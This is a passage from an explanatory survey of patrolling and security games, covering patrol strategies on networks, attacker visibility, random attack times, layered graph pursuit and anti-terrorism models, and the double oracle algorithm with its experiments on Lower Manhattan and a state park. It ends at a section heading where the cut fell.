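*Optimizing periodic patrols against short attacks on the line and other networks* (Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki, 2018) extended this method to every network, for two-period attacks in a periodic game with an even number of periods. Each edge gets a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that the weights at every node add up to at least 1 and the total weight is as small as possible. The value is one divided by this total, and the patroller should pick an edge with probability proportional to its weight and walk back and forth along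 it. On the ring of five, each edge gets weight 1/2, so the total is 5/2 and the value is again 2/5. On the star, all four edges need weight 1, so the value is 1/4. A computer can find the weights quickly even for a large network.

Attacks of three or more periods are harder to analyse, and the best strategies can be less obvious. On a line, the attacker should never choose the room next to an end room, because it gets extra visits from a patroller passing through to check the end room. The timing of the attack can also matter. With six rooms in a row, a shift of five periods and an attack of three, the value is 3/8, or 0.375. To keep the probability of being caught that low, the attacker has to attack the two middle rooms only in the middle of the shift, while attacking the end rooms at any time. An attacker who treated all start times alike would be caught with probability 13/30, or about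 0.43.

Shift length also affects the value. In the one-off game, a longer shift can only help the attacker, who has more start times to choose from. In the periodic game on a ring of four nodes with two-period attacks, the value is 1/2 for every even shift length, but 5/12 for a shift of three periods and 9/20 for a shift of five. Every move on this ring is between an odd-numbered and an even-numbered node, so a patroller who must return to the starting node after an odd number of periods has to stand still at least once.

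### What the solution assumes

The *m*/*n* result rests on four simplifications. Both players know the attack duration, which is the same at every node. All nodes have equal value. The attacker is already at the target, so the patroller can't catch anyone on the way in or out. A patroller who arrives during an attack always notices it.

The simple solutions depend on all rooms being worth the same. Suppose one room in the ring of five holds a painting worth 10 and the others hold paintings worth 1. With two-period attacks, the random tour misses three attacks out of five, so a thief who goes for the valuable painting takes 6 on average. A guard who never left that room would lose at most 1. Alpern, Morton and Papadaki say that unequal values and distances aren't hard to add to the model, but that formulas for the value of the game are then difficult to obtain.

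Patrolling games also assume that an attack will happen, although real attacks are rare. One justification is that patrolling would be pointless under any other assumption. Another is that the patroller may only need to make the target less attractive than another airport or museum. In that case, the interception probability from the patrolling game is one input to a larger game about deterrence, which is not zero-sum.

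### An attacker who can see the patroller

Like the guard on two routes, the patroller can safely announce a mixed strategy, but revealing the patroller's position during the shift can greatly weaken the patrol. An attacker on the ring of five who knows that the tour is clockwise and sees the patroller leave a room can infer that the room will be empty for the next four periods. The tour that was optimal against an attacker who could not see the patroller then never intercepts a two-period attack.

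Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni (2012), in *Patrolling security games*, studied attackers who act while the defender is carrying out a strategy. In their Stackelberg game, the patroller commits to a random rule for moving around the network. The intruder, who knows the rule, also watches the patrol and picks the moment to strike. The three authors showed that this class of games can't be reduced to earlier security games, and designed algorithms for large cases with one patroller and one intruder. In Alpern, Morton and Papadaki's model, by contrast, both players choose at the same time and the attacker learns nothing during the shift.

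*Patrol Security Game* (2024) distinguishes three levels of visibility. With full visibility, the usual assumption in patrolling security games, the attacker learns the patroller's position whenever the patroller reaches any site. With local visibility, the attacker chooses a site first and attacks just after the patroller leaves it. With no visibility, the attacker never learns where the patroller is. In all three cases, the attacker knows the patroller's strategy before the game starts.

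The ring of five shows how much these differences matter. The table compares the clockwise tour with a patroller who tosses a fair coin at each step to choose a direction, when attacks last three periods. It gives the probability of interception against the attacker's best plan. Here an attacker who can see one room can wait there as long as is useful before striking.

| Patrol | Attacker sees nothing | Attacker sees one room | Attacker sees every room |
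|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise tour, random start | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin at every step | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Half the time, the coin-tosser doubles back and visits only two rooms in three periods, which is why its result against an attacker who sees nothing falls from 0.60 to 0.50. An attacker who can see every room strikes when the patroller is two rooms away. The patroller then arrives in time only by taking two steps in the right direction, which happens with probability 1/4. An attacker who sees just one room can do equally well by waiting there after the patroller leaves. If the patroller hasn't come back by the second period, it must be two rooms away, and the attacker strikes.

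### The uniformed patroller

In *The Uniformed Patroller Game*, Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas (2020) worked out how long such an attacker should wait. The patroller wears a uniform, so an attacker waiting at the target can tell whether the patroller is there but can't see anywhere else. An attacker with a delay of *d* begins the attack in the *d*th consecutive period of the patroller's absence. If the patroller comes back sooner, the count starts again.

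The network is a star, with the patroller's base at the centre and *n* locations around it (*n* does not include the base here). The patroller has no memory of earlier moves and goes from the base to each location with the same probability *p*, staying at the base with probability 1 − *np*. After visiting a location, the patroller does best to return to the base at once.

For an attack that takes two periods, the reasoning goes as follows:

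1. In the first period after leaving the attacker's location, the patroller is certainly at the base. If the attack starts now, the patroller interrupts it with probability *p*.
2. In the second period, the attacker knows that the patroller has not come back. The patroller is still at the base with probability (1 − *np*)/(1 − *p*), and is otherwise at another location, too far away to return in time. The chance of interception falls to *p*(1 − *np*)/(1 − *p*).
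3. In the third period, a patroller who was at another location is back at the base, so the chance of interception goes up again. It never falls as low as in the second period, and *d* = 2 is the best delay.

A patroller who never waits at the base has *p* = 1/*n*, and the formula in the second step gives zero, because the attacker can wait until the patroller must be at another location. The patroller therefore has to stay at the base some of the time to be unpredictable. With four locations, the best choice is *p* ≈ 0.134, so a patroller at the base stays there 46 per cent of the time. The probability of interception is then about 0.072. Without the uniform, it would be 0.25, as in the star of five rooms above.

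The uniform cuts the patroller's chances by a factor of about 3.5 in this example. For a two-period attack and *n* locations, the interception probability with a uniform is exactly 2*n* − 1 − 2√(*n*(*n* − 1)). When *n* is large, this is close to 1/(4*n*), compared with 1/*n* without a uniform, so the factor approaches four. Other attack durations give smaller losses. If *m* is odd and there are many locations, the uniform lowers the interception probability by a fraction 1/*m*, which is a third for a three-period attack. With four locations and *m* = 3, the probability falls from 0.34 to 0.25.

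A delay of two periods is optimal for every attack duration and every number of locations on the star. When *m* is even, it is the only optimal delay. When *m* is odd, the patroller should never wait at the base, and every delay is then equally good for the attacker. In an earlier paper with the same title, however, Alpern and Katsikas (2019) let the patroller move only along the edges of a general graph and found that another delay is best on some graphs. They also considered an attacker who can see which way the patroller leaves.

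In Kyle Lin's 2019 model of several patrollers who follow fixed paths around a perimeter, wearing a uniform did not lower the probability of interception. Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas suggest that this is partly because a patroller who has passed the attacker in that model never returns, so the attacker only has to worry about the next one. They say that real patrollers wear uniforms because a visible patrol deters people from attacking at all, but their own model can't test this because its attacker always attacks.

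### Random attack times and overlooked attacks

An attacker picking a lock may not know how long it will take, and some locks are harder than others. *A Graph Patrol Problem with Random Attack Times* (Lin, Atkinson and colleagues, 2013) gives each node its own probability distribution of attack times, known to both players, and its own level of damage from a successful attack. The paper considers both a strategic attacker, who chooses the node that will hurt the patroller most, and a random attacker, who picks nodes with probabilities that the patroller knows.

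A patroller facing random attackers can decide where to go next by remembering only how many periods have passed since the last visit to each node. The best patrol can then be computed exactly, but the number of possible combinations of these times soon becomes too large. Lin and colleagues therefore gave each node an index, a score for how much a visit is worth given the time since the last one, and had the patroller compare routes a few steps ahead.

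Such scores can lead to poor patrols. Suppose attacks take 2 periods at one node and 2.5 at another, and nine in ten attacks are on the second node. A patroller who alternates between the nodes catches every attack. But one version of the method counted each visit as a reward that grew with the time since the last visit. With a two-step lookahead, it kept the patroller at the first node for an extra period to collect a bigger reward at the second. The patroller then visited the second node only every three periods and missed a sixth of the attacks there. Lin and colleagues preferred a version that counts the penalty for leaving nodes unvisited instead.

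They tested the preferred method against random attackers in 1,000 randomly generated cases for each type of network. On six-node rings, it let through on average less than 0.5 per cent more attacks than the best possible patrol, while a patroller who kept walking round the ring let through about 20 per cent more. The closed tour is optimal when all nodes are alike but a poor choice when they differ. Part of this gap arises because the patroller knows which nodes attackers prefer, which a patroller facing a strategic attacker doesn't know.

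For strategic attackers, Lin and colleagues listed good patrol patterns and solved the zero-sum game in which the patroller picks a pattern and the attacker picks a node. Lin, Atkinson and Glazebrook (2014), in *Optimal Patrol to Uncover Threats in Time When Detection Is Imperfect*, improved on this by building the list step by step. Their algorithm solves the game with the current patterns, finds a good patrol against the attacker's resulting mixed strategy, adds it to the list and repeats until it finds no new pattern.

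The 2014 paper also dropped the assumption that an inspection always reveals an attack in progress. Each node has its own detection probability, since a drone, for example, may find a target more easily in desert than in forest.

This makes planning considerably harder, because the patroller has to keep track of every recent inspection, not just the time since the last visit. If the patroller inspected a node two, three and four periods ago, a long attack would have had to escape notice three times, so one is less likely to be still going on than if the only inspection was two periods ago. With seven nodes, all joined to each other, and attacks of up to seven periods, there are 7⁶ = 117,649 possible histories. The patroller can ignore what those inspections found, however, since in this model attackers arrive at random and independently of one another.

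Against strategic attackers, the 2014 method's results were on average within about 1 per cent of the optimum on networks small enough to solve exactly. On a fully connected network of six nodes, it took about 2 seconds, while the exact method took 396 seconds.

The 2014 paper shows that a fixed number of inspections of a node over a long period detects the most attacks when the inspections are equally spaced. This assumes that attackers arrive at random moments and can't see the patroller. An attacker who could watch the node would start just after an inspection and know exactly how much time was left, so the case for unpredictable patrols still holds against such an attacker.

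*Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2025) combines several of these features in a leader-follower game, where each target has its own attack time, cost and probability of detection. It also covers targets where damage grows with each unit of time until the patroller arrives. *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (2026) also studies such attacks, which have no fixed duration after which they succeed. The patroller tries to keep the expected time to discovery low wherever the attack occurs. In *Patrol Security Game*, the attacker chooses how long to stay, collecting a gain in each period and incurring a penalty if caught.

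### Attacks anywhere along a road or pipeline

An attacker can strike a pipeline at any point along its length. *Continuous Patrolling Games* (Alpern, Bui and colleagues, 2020) replaces the nodes with a network of total length μ. The patroller moves at speed 1, and an attack at any point takes time α. If the patroller can travel every stretch exactly once and return to the start, the value is α/μ. The argument is the same as on the ring. The patroller starts at a random point of the tour, and the attacker strikes at a random point of the network.

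Dead ends make the network harder to protect. A patroller who walks to the end of a road and turns straight back passes the last few metres twice in quick succession, so the second pass catches almost no attacks that the first missed. Alpern, Bui and colleagues therefore have the patroller wait for a time α at each dead end. The patrol follows a tour that covers every stretch of road twice without doubling back anywhere else. If there are *l* dead ends, the tour takes 2μ + *l*α and passes every point at two times at least α apart. If the tour starts at a random moment, the patroller intercepts any attack with probability at least 2α/(2μ + *l*α).

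The attacker can hold the patroller to this figure when attacks are short enough that α is at most the length of the shortest loop and at most twice the length of the shortest dead-end road. On a branching network of total length 9 with five dead ends, the patroller intercepts an attack of length 2 with probability 2/(9 + 5) = 1/7. On a network of the same length without dead ends, the probability would be 2/9. For an attack of length 1/2 on a single road of length 1, it is 1/3, and bending the road into a circle raises it to 1/2.

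The restriction to short attacks may not matter much in practice, since a real attacker wants to leave as soon as possible. For longer attacks, Alpern, Bui and colleagues conjectured a formula for trees (networks without loops) and proved it in some cases. Bui and Lidbetter (2022), in *Optimal Patrolling Strategies for Trees and Complete Networks*, proved that the patrol behind the conjecture is optimal on every tree. This patrol is also easy to compute, unlike optimal patrols in the version with separate nodes, where even a row of rooms has a very complicated solution.

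## One model in which both sides move: layered graph security games

In the layered graph security games of Černý and colleagues, both the patroller and the attacker have to travel, whereas in a patrolling game only the patroller does. The attacker may run into the patrol on the way, and the payoff depends on whether their routes come close enough for the patrol to make an arrest.

The same form covers several applications. In a plain pursuit game, an evader tries not to meet the patrol for a fixed number of steps. With small changes to the map, the attacker has to stay at a target to set up a bomb. With exits and a delay factor, the attacker can represent a supply convoy in a hurry or an intruder who wants to stay as long as possible. The model also covers much of the escape game of Zhang, An and colleagues.

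### From a street map to a layered graph

Take three street corners in a row, A, B and C, with one street from A to B and another from B to C. A patrol starts at A and has three time steps. In each step it can wait or go to a neighbouring corner. The map becomes a layered graph as follows:

1. Write down all three corners once for each moment, from time 0 to time 3. "B at time 1" and "B at time 2" are now different nodes, and the nodes for one moment form a layer.
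2. Draw an arc for everything the patrol could do. "B at time 1" has three arcs, to A, B and C at time 2. Every arc leads from one layer to the next.
3. Drop the nodes that the patrol can't reach. It can only be at A at time 0, and only at A or B at time 1, which leaves nine nodes.
4. Read each path from the first layer to the last as a pure strategy. The path A, B, B, C means "go to B, wait there, then go to C". There are 12 such paths.

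The attacker's graph is built the same way, with a different starting point and possibly different arcs. For example, police may have shortcuts, and an attacker may be willing to drive against the traffic. The arcs can also change from layer to layer, so a ferry that leaves at time 5 is an arc that exists only at that time.

Merging all histories that lead to the same corner at the same time saves a lot of space. With 20 steps instead of three, the patrol's graph has 60 nodes but more than 38 million routes. A game tree, the usual way of representing a game that unfolds over time, would need a separate branch for each route.

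To prepare real maps, Černý and colleagues took street networks from OpenStreetMap, merged nearby junctions, and cut the streets into equal pieces so that everyone covers the same distance in a step. In Lower Manhattan, each piece is about as long as a city block is wide. Merging junctions makes the graph smaller and lets a patrol catch somebody just around the corner.

### What counts as a meeting, and what it costs

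The interdiction function *R* takes one move by the defender and one by the attacker. It equals 1 if the defender can catch the attacker when they make these moves, and 0 otherwise. In the pursuit experiments, *R* is 1 when both moves end at the same corner at the same time. If the patrol goes from A to B while the attacker goes from C to B, they meet and *R* is 1. If the patrol goes from A to B while the attacker goes from B to A, they pass each other and *R* is 0. A modeller can also set *R* to 1 for that pair of moves, for any two moves within range of a sensor, or for pairs with no geographic connection.

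For a patrol route *d* and an attacker route *a*, the number of meetings is

*N*(*d*, *a*) = Σ Σ *R*(*e*, *f*),

where the sums run over every move *e* in the patrol's route and every move *f* in the attacker's. There are two ways to turn this into a payoff:

- Under additive payoffs, the attacker gets −*N*(*d*, *a*), so each meeting costs the attacker 1.
- Under all-or-nothing payoffs, the attacker gets *r*(*a*), the value of the place where the route ends, if *N*(*d*, *a*) = 0. If there is at least one meeting, the attacker gets nothing.

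The game is zero-sum whether payoffs are additive or all-or-nothing. Additive payoffs suit speeding, because a driver can be fined repeatedly, while all-or-nothing payoffs suit drink-driving, because an arrest ends the journey. Most security problems, including the patrolling games of the previous section, call for all-or-nothing payoffs.

### Two forks and one patrol

A small example in the paper shows how much the choice of rule matters. The attacker goes up or down at each of two successive forks, which gives the four routes UU, UD, DU and DD. The patrol chooses the upper or lower side at the start and stays on it. The players meet whenever they use the same arc, and every attacker route is worth 1. The table gives the number of meetings.

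| | UU | UD | DU | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol on the upper side | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patrol on the lower side | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Under both rules the patrol should toss a coin. With additive payoffs, the attacker then meets the patrol once on average, whichever route it takes. The attacker's equilibrium strategies are those that play UU and DD equally often. These include tossing a coin at each fork and never playing UU or DD.

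With all-or-nothing payoffs, UD and DU always fail because they run into the patrol whichever side it is on. UU escapes a patrol on the lower side, and DD escapes one on the upper side. The attacker's only equilibrium strategy is to play UU and DD half the time each, which gives a 1/2 probability of escape. An attacker who favoured UU would escape less often against a patrol on the upper side.

An attacker who plays this way has to remember the first choice at the second fork. If the attacker went up and is still free, the patrol must be on the lower side, because a patrol on the upper side would already have made the arrest. The attacker should therefore go up again. If an attacker who forgets the first choice goes up with probability *p* at the first fork and *q* at the second, the chance of escape is *pq* against a patrol on the lower side and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) against one on the upper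 side. No choice of *p* and *q* makes both larger than 1/4, so forgetting halves the chance of escape the attacker can guarantee.

The attacker in this example never sees the patrol and can learn about it only from not having been arrested yet. The attacker can make this inference before setting out, because a plan doesn't need to cover what to do after an arrest. The uniformed patroller's opponent made a similar inference from the patroller's absence. On a larger map the conclusion is rarely so certain, but each step without an arrest still rules out some patrol routes and makes others more likely.

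Černý and colleagues point out that a program learning such a game by playing against itself therefore needs the route so far as input, not just the current position. They also know of examples where both players have the same map but still need memory because the targets differ in value. Based on their experiments, they conjecture that an equilibrium without memory exists if both players have the same moves, all targets are worth the same, and a meeting means using the same arc at the same time.

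### Additive games and flows

Washburn and Wood described an evader's mixed strategy by the chance of using each arc, and the same idea solves the additive game. Let *x*(*e*) be the chance that the patrol makes move *e*, and *y*(*f*) the chance that the attacker makes move *f*. The expected number of meetings is

Σ Σ *R*(*e*, *f*) *x*(*e*) *y*(*f*).

How the moves combine into routes does not affect the expected payoff, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Each player therefore chooses only one number per arc, the probability of using it, and the chance of arriving at a node must equal the chance of leaving it. Numbers that obey this rule form a flow. For the three corners and 20 steps, the patrol chooses 133 numbers instead of more than 38 million.

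Once the patrol has chosen its flow, each attacker move *f* has a price, Σ *R*(*e*, *f*) *x*(*e*), which is the expected number of meetings on that move. The attacker looks for the cheapest route, and the patrol wants to make that route as expensive as possible. If *c*(*v*) stands for the cost of finishing from node *v* as cheaply as possible, the patrol's problem is to maximise *c*(start), subject to

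*c*(*v*) ≤ Σ *R*(*e*, *f*) *x*(*e*) + *c*(*w*) for every attacker move *f* from *v* to *w*,

with *c* equal to zero in the last layer. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which every formula is a weighted sum, and its size grows in proportion to the graph. Standard methods solve it in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. To carry out the solution, a patrol that reaches a corner picks its next move with probability proportional to the flow on each arc. It needs no memory.

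The method fails for all-or-nothing payoffs because a flow doesn't record which moves occur together on a path. At the two forks, an attacker who tosses a coin each time and one who chooses UU or DD with equal probability both use every branch half the time, so their flows are identical. But the coin-tosser escapes a quarter of the time, while the attacker who remembers the first move escapes half the time.

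### Why all-or-nothing games are hard

Finding an equilibrium under all-or-nothing payoffs is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of scheduling, packing and logic problems, for which nobody has found one. Černý and colleagues prove this by adapting an argument that Zhang, An and colleagues made for a game with several defenders.

The argument starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. It asks whether one can make a list of yes-or-no variables true or false so that every clause in another list holds. A typical clause is "*x*₁ is true, or *x*₂ is false, or *x*₃ is true". Any such problem can become a game:

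1. The defender walks along a chain with one fork for each variable, so each route sets every variable to true or false.
2. The attacker picks a clause and walks along a lane that belongs to it, one step per variable.
3. At step *i*, *R* is 1 if the defender's choice for variable *i* makes the attacker's clause hold. Every lane is worth 1 to an attacker who gets through.

If some setting of the variables satisfies all the clauses, the defender can walk the corresponding route and catch the attacker in every lane, so the attacker gets 0. Conversely, suppose the attacker gets 0 at equilibrium. Then every route the defender ever uses must catch the attacker in every lane, because otherwise the attacker could pick a lane that one of these routes misses and sometimes escape. Each such route corresponds to a setting that satisfies all the clauses. So a fast algorithm for solving these games would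 also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The players in this proof never share a street. They "meet" only because *R* can be any list of pairs, so the proof doesn't show that games with ordinary arrests on an ordinary street map are hard. The next result comes closer to showing this, since it needs only the rule that players meet when they use the same arc.

Even finding a best response is NP-hard, by reduction from MAX-SAT, the problem of setting true/false variables to satisfy as many clauses as possible. The graph has the variables in a row, with three parallel arcs from each one to the next, marked "true", "false" and "skip". The attacker has one route for each clause and picks among them at random. A route takes the "true" arc if its clause needs the variable to be true, the "false" arc if it needs it to be false, and the "skip" arc if the variable doesn't appear. The defender can use only the "true"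 and "false" arcs, so each patrol route sets every variable. A patrol route meets an attacker route exactly when its setting satisfies the clause, so the best patrol route is the setting that satisfies the most clauses. If the players swap roles, the attacker has to satisfy as few clauses as possible, which is also hard. Checking a proposed equilibrium may be hard too, since the natural way to do it is to compute each player's best response.

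Additive payoffs make a game easy only if both players choose a path. *Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) studies a driver who picks a route while an opponent damages road links within a budget. Each damaged link on the route adds a penalty to the driver's travel time, so the payoffs are additive. Even if there is only one road, made of many links that each use up their own amount of the budget and carry their own penalty, the opponent has to find the links with the largest total penalty that the budget allows. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard but can be solved quickly if the budget amounts or the penalties are whole numbers of moderate size.

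### The double oracle

Since flows don't work, a solver for all-or-nothing games has to deal with whole routes, and there are far too many to list. The double oracle algorithm gets around this by starting with a few routes and adding more only when they would help:

1. Give each player a small set of routes, perhaps just one.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players may use only those routes. This is quick because the game is small and zero-sum.
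3. For each player, search the whole graph for a best response to the other player's equilibrium strategy.
4. If a best response improves on the equilibrium, add it to that player's set and go back to step 2. If neither does, stop.

The two-fork example takes four rounds if the patrol starts with the upper side and the attacker starts with UD.

| Round | Patrol's set | Attacker's set | Equilibrium of the small game | Route to add |
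|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upper | UD | Attacker never escapes | DD |
| 2 | Upper | UD, DD | Attacker plays DD and always escapes | Lower |
| 3 | Upper, lower | UD, DD | Patrol takes the lower side, attacker never escapes | UU |
| 4 | Upper, lower | UD, DD, UU | Patrol tosses a coin, attacker mixes UU and DD, escapes half the time | None |

The algorithm never had to look at DU. When it stops, the result is an equilibrium of the whole game, because step 3 searched all the routes and found nothing better. In practice, Černý and colleagues stop a little earlier, when an upper and a lower bound on the value of the game differ by no more than 0.001. The upper bound is the most that an attacker could get against the current patrol, which is the payoff of the attacker's best response. The lower bound is the least to which a patrol could hold the current attacker, which is the attacker's payoff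 against the patrol's best response.

Step 3 is the slow part because best responses are NP-hard to find. The solver writes each search as a mixed-integer linear program, like the one behind ARMOR. The patrol's program has a yes-or-no variable for each arc and, for each route in the attacker's current mix, a variable that records whether the patrol catches that route. The program grows with the number of routes the opponent uses, so the method relies on equilibria that use few routes.

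They saved the most time by interrupting the search after one second and adding the best route found so far. The solver often finds a good route quickly and spends the rest of its time proving that no better one exists. But an interrupted search may miss a better route and make the two numbers look closer than they are, so they ran a full search every 20 rounds to decide whether the algorithm could stop. They also tried deleting routes that had gone unused for 50 rounds, but hardly any qualified, because most routes kept reappearing in later equilibria.

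The double oracle algorithm is not guaranteed to finish in a small number of rounds. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) gives an example in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. The winner scores 1, or 2 if the winning number is higher by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both players name the highest number allowed, so each uses a single strategy. But the best response to an opponent who always names 41 is 42, so double oracle moves up one number at a time. If players spell out their numbers as 20 binary digits, there are about a million numbers. From a random start, the algorithm needs hundreds of thousands of rounds on average, although the game has only a few dozen states. It may need fewer rounds on street maps, but the evidence for that comes from experiments.

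### Pursuit on a grid and in Lower Manhattan

Černý and colleagues tested the algorithm on plain pursuit games with two maps. One was a 5×5 grid of intersections, with the players starting in opposite corners. They deleted each street from this grid with probability 0.1, separately for each player. The other map was Lower Manhattan, with 87 nodes and 191 streets, where both players could choose among several starting points. An evader who finished uncaught scored the value of its final location, a random whole number from 1 to 10. They lengthened the game step by step, solved 20 random versions at each length, and gave every method six hours per game.

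They compared double oracle with a linear program that lists every route of both players. The linear program could not solve even games of modest size within six hours. Double oracle handled much larger games, with up to about ten million routes on the grid and up to about a billion in Lower Manhattan. In Lower Manhattan, double oracle ran up to about three times faster with one-second searches than with full searches, and the final sets of routes were almost the same size.

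The equilibria used very few of the available routes, far fewer than one in a thousand in the largest games. When it stopped, the algorithm had collected only two to five times as many routes as the equilibrium needed, so it spent little computation on bad ones. On the grid, later rounds were slower because each new route made the best-response programs bigger.

The later route-planning game can be solved on larger maps because its best responses are easier to compute. The driver's is a shortest-path problem and the opponent's is a knapsack problem. On a map of southern California with 56,410 nodes, double oracle took 84 seconds and 140 rounds with the largest budget, using a looser stopping rule of 0.1. The opponent chooses links and doesn't travel, so games in which both players move are still limited to much smaller maps.

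The random target values are a weakness of the pursuit tests. In *GUARD*, Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025) built security games from public data, such as tracked elephant movements in a Cameroonian park and the hospitals, schools and power lines of New York, and compared them with randomised versions. In zero-sum games about the park, equilibria used only about 40 to 70 per cent as many strategies with the real data as with random payoffs, and double oracle usually finished sooner. This suggests that random values can make a game look harder to solve than it is.

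Random values can also make the defender look better. In a non-zero-sum game set in Manhattan's Chinatown, where the defender committed first, the defender's best payoff was −0.43 with values based on population and building type, and −0.21 with random values. Neither test used a pursuit game in which both sides move, but together they are a good reason not to estimate running times or escape rates for a real city from a map with random values.

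### Routes fixed in advance

Both players choose their whole route before the first step and get no new information after that, so a patrol can't turn towards an attacker across a square, and an attacker can't avoid a police car at the next corner. As in the patrolling games, the equilibrium patrol is safe against an attacker who knows its probabilities, but not against one who can watch the patrol as it moves.

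The all-or-nothing rule also cannot represent a patrol that meets the attacker but fails to make the arrest, as a boat crew in Boston might. Each side moves as a single unit. A modeller could represent two patrol cars by having each node record both positions, but in Lower Manhattan that would increase the number of nodes per layer from 87 to 7,569.

Adding observations would be a much bigger change. A strategy would become a plan for where to go after every possible sighting, rather than a route, and the model would need a game tree to track who has seen what. Poker programs solve games of this kind, but the time needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of steps.

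## Planting a bomb before a patrol arrives

In the anti-terrorism game of Černý and colleagues, the attacker travels to a target, stays there for a fixed set-up time, and gains the target's value when the device goes off. The attacker gets nothing if the patrol meets them on the way or during the set-up, or if the game ends before the set-up is complete. In the pursuit game, by contrast, an evader only has to stay free until time runs out.

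### Waiting vertices

A node such as "market at time 6" no longer holds enough information. Someone who has just walked into the market and someone who has spent two steps preparing a device there are in the same place at the same time, but only one of them is about to succeed. The solution is to add "waiting" vertices, extra copies of each location that record how far the set-up has got. Each node then has a place, a time and a counter *w*, the number of set-up steps completed:

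1. While *w* is 0, the attacker can move or wait as in the pursuit game.
2. At any location, the attacker can start the set-up instead, which raises *w* to 1.
3. After that there is no choice left. The attacker stays put and *w* rises by one per step.
4. When *w* reaches the set-up time, the device goes off. The path then runs on in the same place, with *w* unchanged, until the last layer.

A path scores the target's value only if its counter has reached the set-up time by the last layer. With a set-up time of two, each layer needs three copies of the map, so each layer for Lower Manhattan has 261 nodes instead of 87.

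The interdiction function *R* also depends on the counter. A meeting counts as it does in pursuit before the set-up and on every step when the counter rises. After the explosion *R* is 0, because an arrest can no longer prevent the harm. With a set-up time of two, the patrol therefore has three chances to catch the attacker at the target, on arrival and at the end of each set-up step. This corresponds to an attack duration of three in a patrolling game.

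Černý and colleagues illustrate the graph with a 2×2 grid of corners, a set-up time of one and a horizon of three, where the first step only places the attacker on the map. Suppose all four streets are open and the attacker starts in the south-east corner. After one move, the attacker is in the south-east, north-east or south-west corner with no device, or in the south-east corner with a device that has just gone off. After two moves, there are seven possible nodes, made up of all four corners without a device and every corner except the north-west with one. A device goes off on only four of the 13 routes. The attacker can set up in the south-east at once, wait there for a step before setting up, or walk to either neighbouring corner and set up there. The north-west corner is safe because getting there uses up both moves. A patrol that reaches the south-east corner after one move is in time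 to stop an attacker who sets up at once, but after two moves it is too late.

### One patrol and two targets

Suppose the patrol's base lies between a market worth 6 and a station worth 10, one step from each. The attacker's flat is one step from the market and two from the station, along streets the patrol doesn't use. The game lasts five steps.

If the set-up time is zero, the device goes off on arrival, so the patrol has to be at the target at the moment the attacker gets there. (Read literally, the paper's formulas give a different result for zero, in which the attacker stays exposed until the end, as in the pursuit game.) The patrol can cover only one target at a time. If it goes to the market with probability *p* and stays there, and otherwise goes to the station, the attacker expects 6(1 − *p*) from the market and 10*p* from the station. Both equal 3.75 at *p* = 3/8. The attacker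 can guarantee 3.75 by arriving at time 2, at the market with probability 5/8 and at the station with probability 3/8.

With a set-up time of two, the attacker has to arrive by time 3. That leaves the market at times 1, 2 or 3 and the station at times 2 or 3. Each attack now exposes the attacker for three moments in a row, and the patrol can walk from one target to the other in two steps, so it can often check both. These are the patrol's best routes:

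| Patrol's route | Attacks it misses | Probability of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Market at time 1, station at 3, market at 5 | Market from time 2 | 5/16 |
| Market until time 2, station from 4 | Market from time 3 | 5/16 |
| Market until time 3, station at 5 | Station from time 2 | 3/16 |
| Station until time 2, market from 4 | Market from time 1, station from time 3 | 3/16 |

An attack on the market from time 2 or 3 is worth 6 × 5/16 = 1.875, and an attack on the station is worth 10 × 3/16 = 1.875. The attacker can guarantee this much by choosing each of the two later market attacks with probability 5/16 and each of the two station attacks with probability 3/16, because every patrol route misses at least one of the four. Two steps of set-up halve the expected loss from 3.75 to 1.875.

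In a four-step game, the patrol could visit the market at time 2 and the station at time 4 and stop every possible attack. In any game of six or more steps, the attacker expects 15/7, or about 2.14. The patrol limits the attacker to this by staying at the station with probability 1/7 and otherwise walking back and forth between the targets from a random starting point. A round trip takes four steps, so a walking patrol misses a quarter of attacks that expose the attacker for three moments. With a set-up time of three, it would miss none.

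### Tests on the grid and in Lower Manhattan

Černý and colleagues solved anti-terrorism games on the two maps they had used for pursuit, with a set-up time of two and the same random target values from 1 to 10. On the grid, with streets again removed at random, the defender started in a corner and the attacker at an adjacent intersection. In Lower Manhattan, the defender had one starting point and the attacker could start at any node next to it.

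The double oracle algorithm solved these games faster than the pursuit games on the same maps. Černý and colleagues attribute this to best responses being harder to compute in pursuit. It may also help that an attacker who has started setting up the bomb has no decisions left. Some of the difference could come from the starting positions, because the players in the grid pursuit games started in opposite corners, while the bomber started next to the patrol.

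The patrol also behaved differently in two solved games with the same map and target values. The pursuit patrol circled the area where the attacker started, while the anti-terrorism patrol moved towards the most valuable targets. This makes sense, since an evader can be anywhere when the game ends, but a bomber has to spend three moments at a place worth bombing. The paper describes these solutions as typical but does not measure how often the pattern occurs.

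### Poachers in Minnewaska State Park

The same game can describe poaching, where the attacker needs two steps to poach an animal rather than to prepare a bomb. Černý and colleagues used a map of Minnewaska State Park in New York State, with 138 nodes and 201 edges. They placed four animal habitats at random within a diagonal band and gave each a random score between 0 and 1. An intersection's value was the sum of the four scores, each divided by the intersection's distance from that habitat. Rangers could drive along selected paved roads in a single step, but could not catch anyone while driving.

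The running time fell when the game reached about ten billion routes, although bigger games usually take longer to solve. In one example with a horizon of 20 steps, the poacher randomized among many routes to sites in the middle of the park. At 21 steps, the poacher had just enough time to reach an intersection beside a rich habitat in the north-west, and the equilibrium became much simpler, with almost all the poaching routes leading there.

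The formula for the values exaggerated this effect. Dividing by distance makes a site 10 metres from a habitat worth 100 times as much as one a kilometre away, and the value grows without limit as the distance shrinks. When Černý and colleagues replaced it with exp(−distance), which levels off close to the habitat, the drop in running time and the large differences between random maps disappeared. A real park may well have one site worth far more than the rest, but that depends on the animals, and the modeller has to find out before trusting the patrol plan.

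### How real attacks differ

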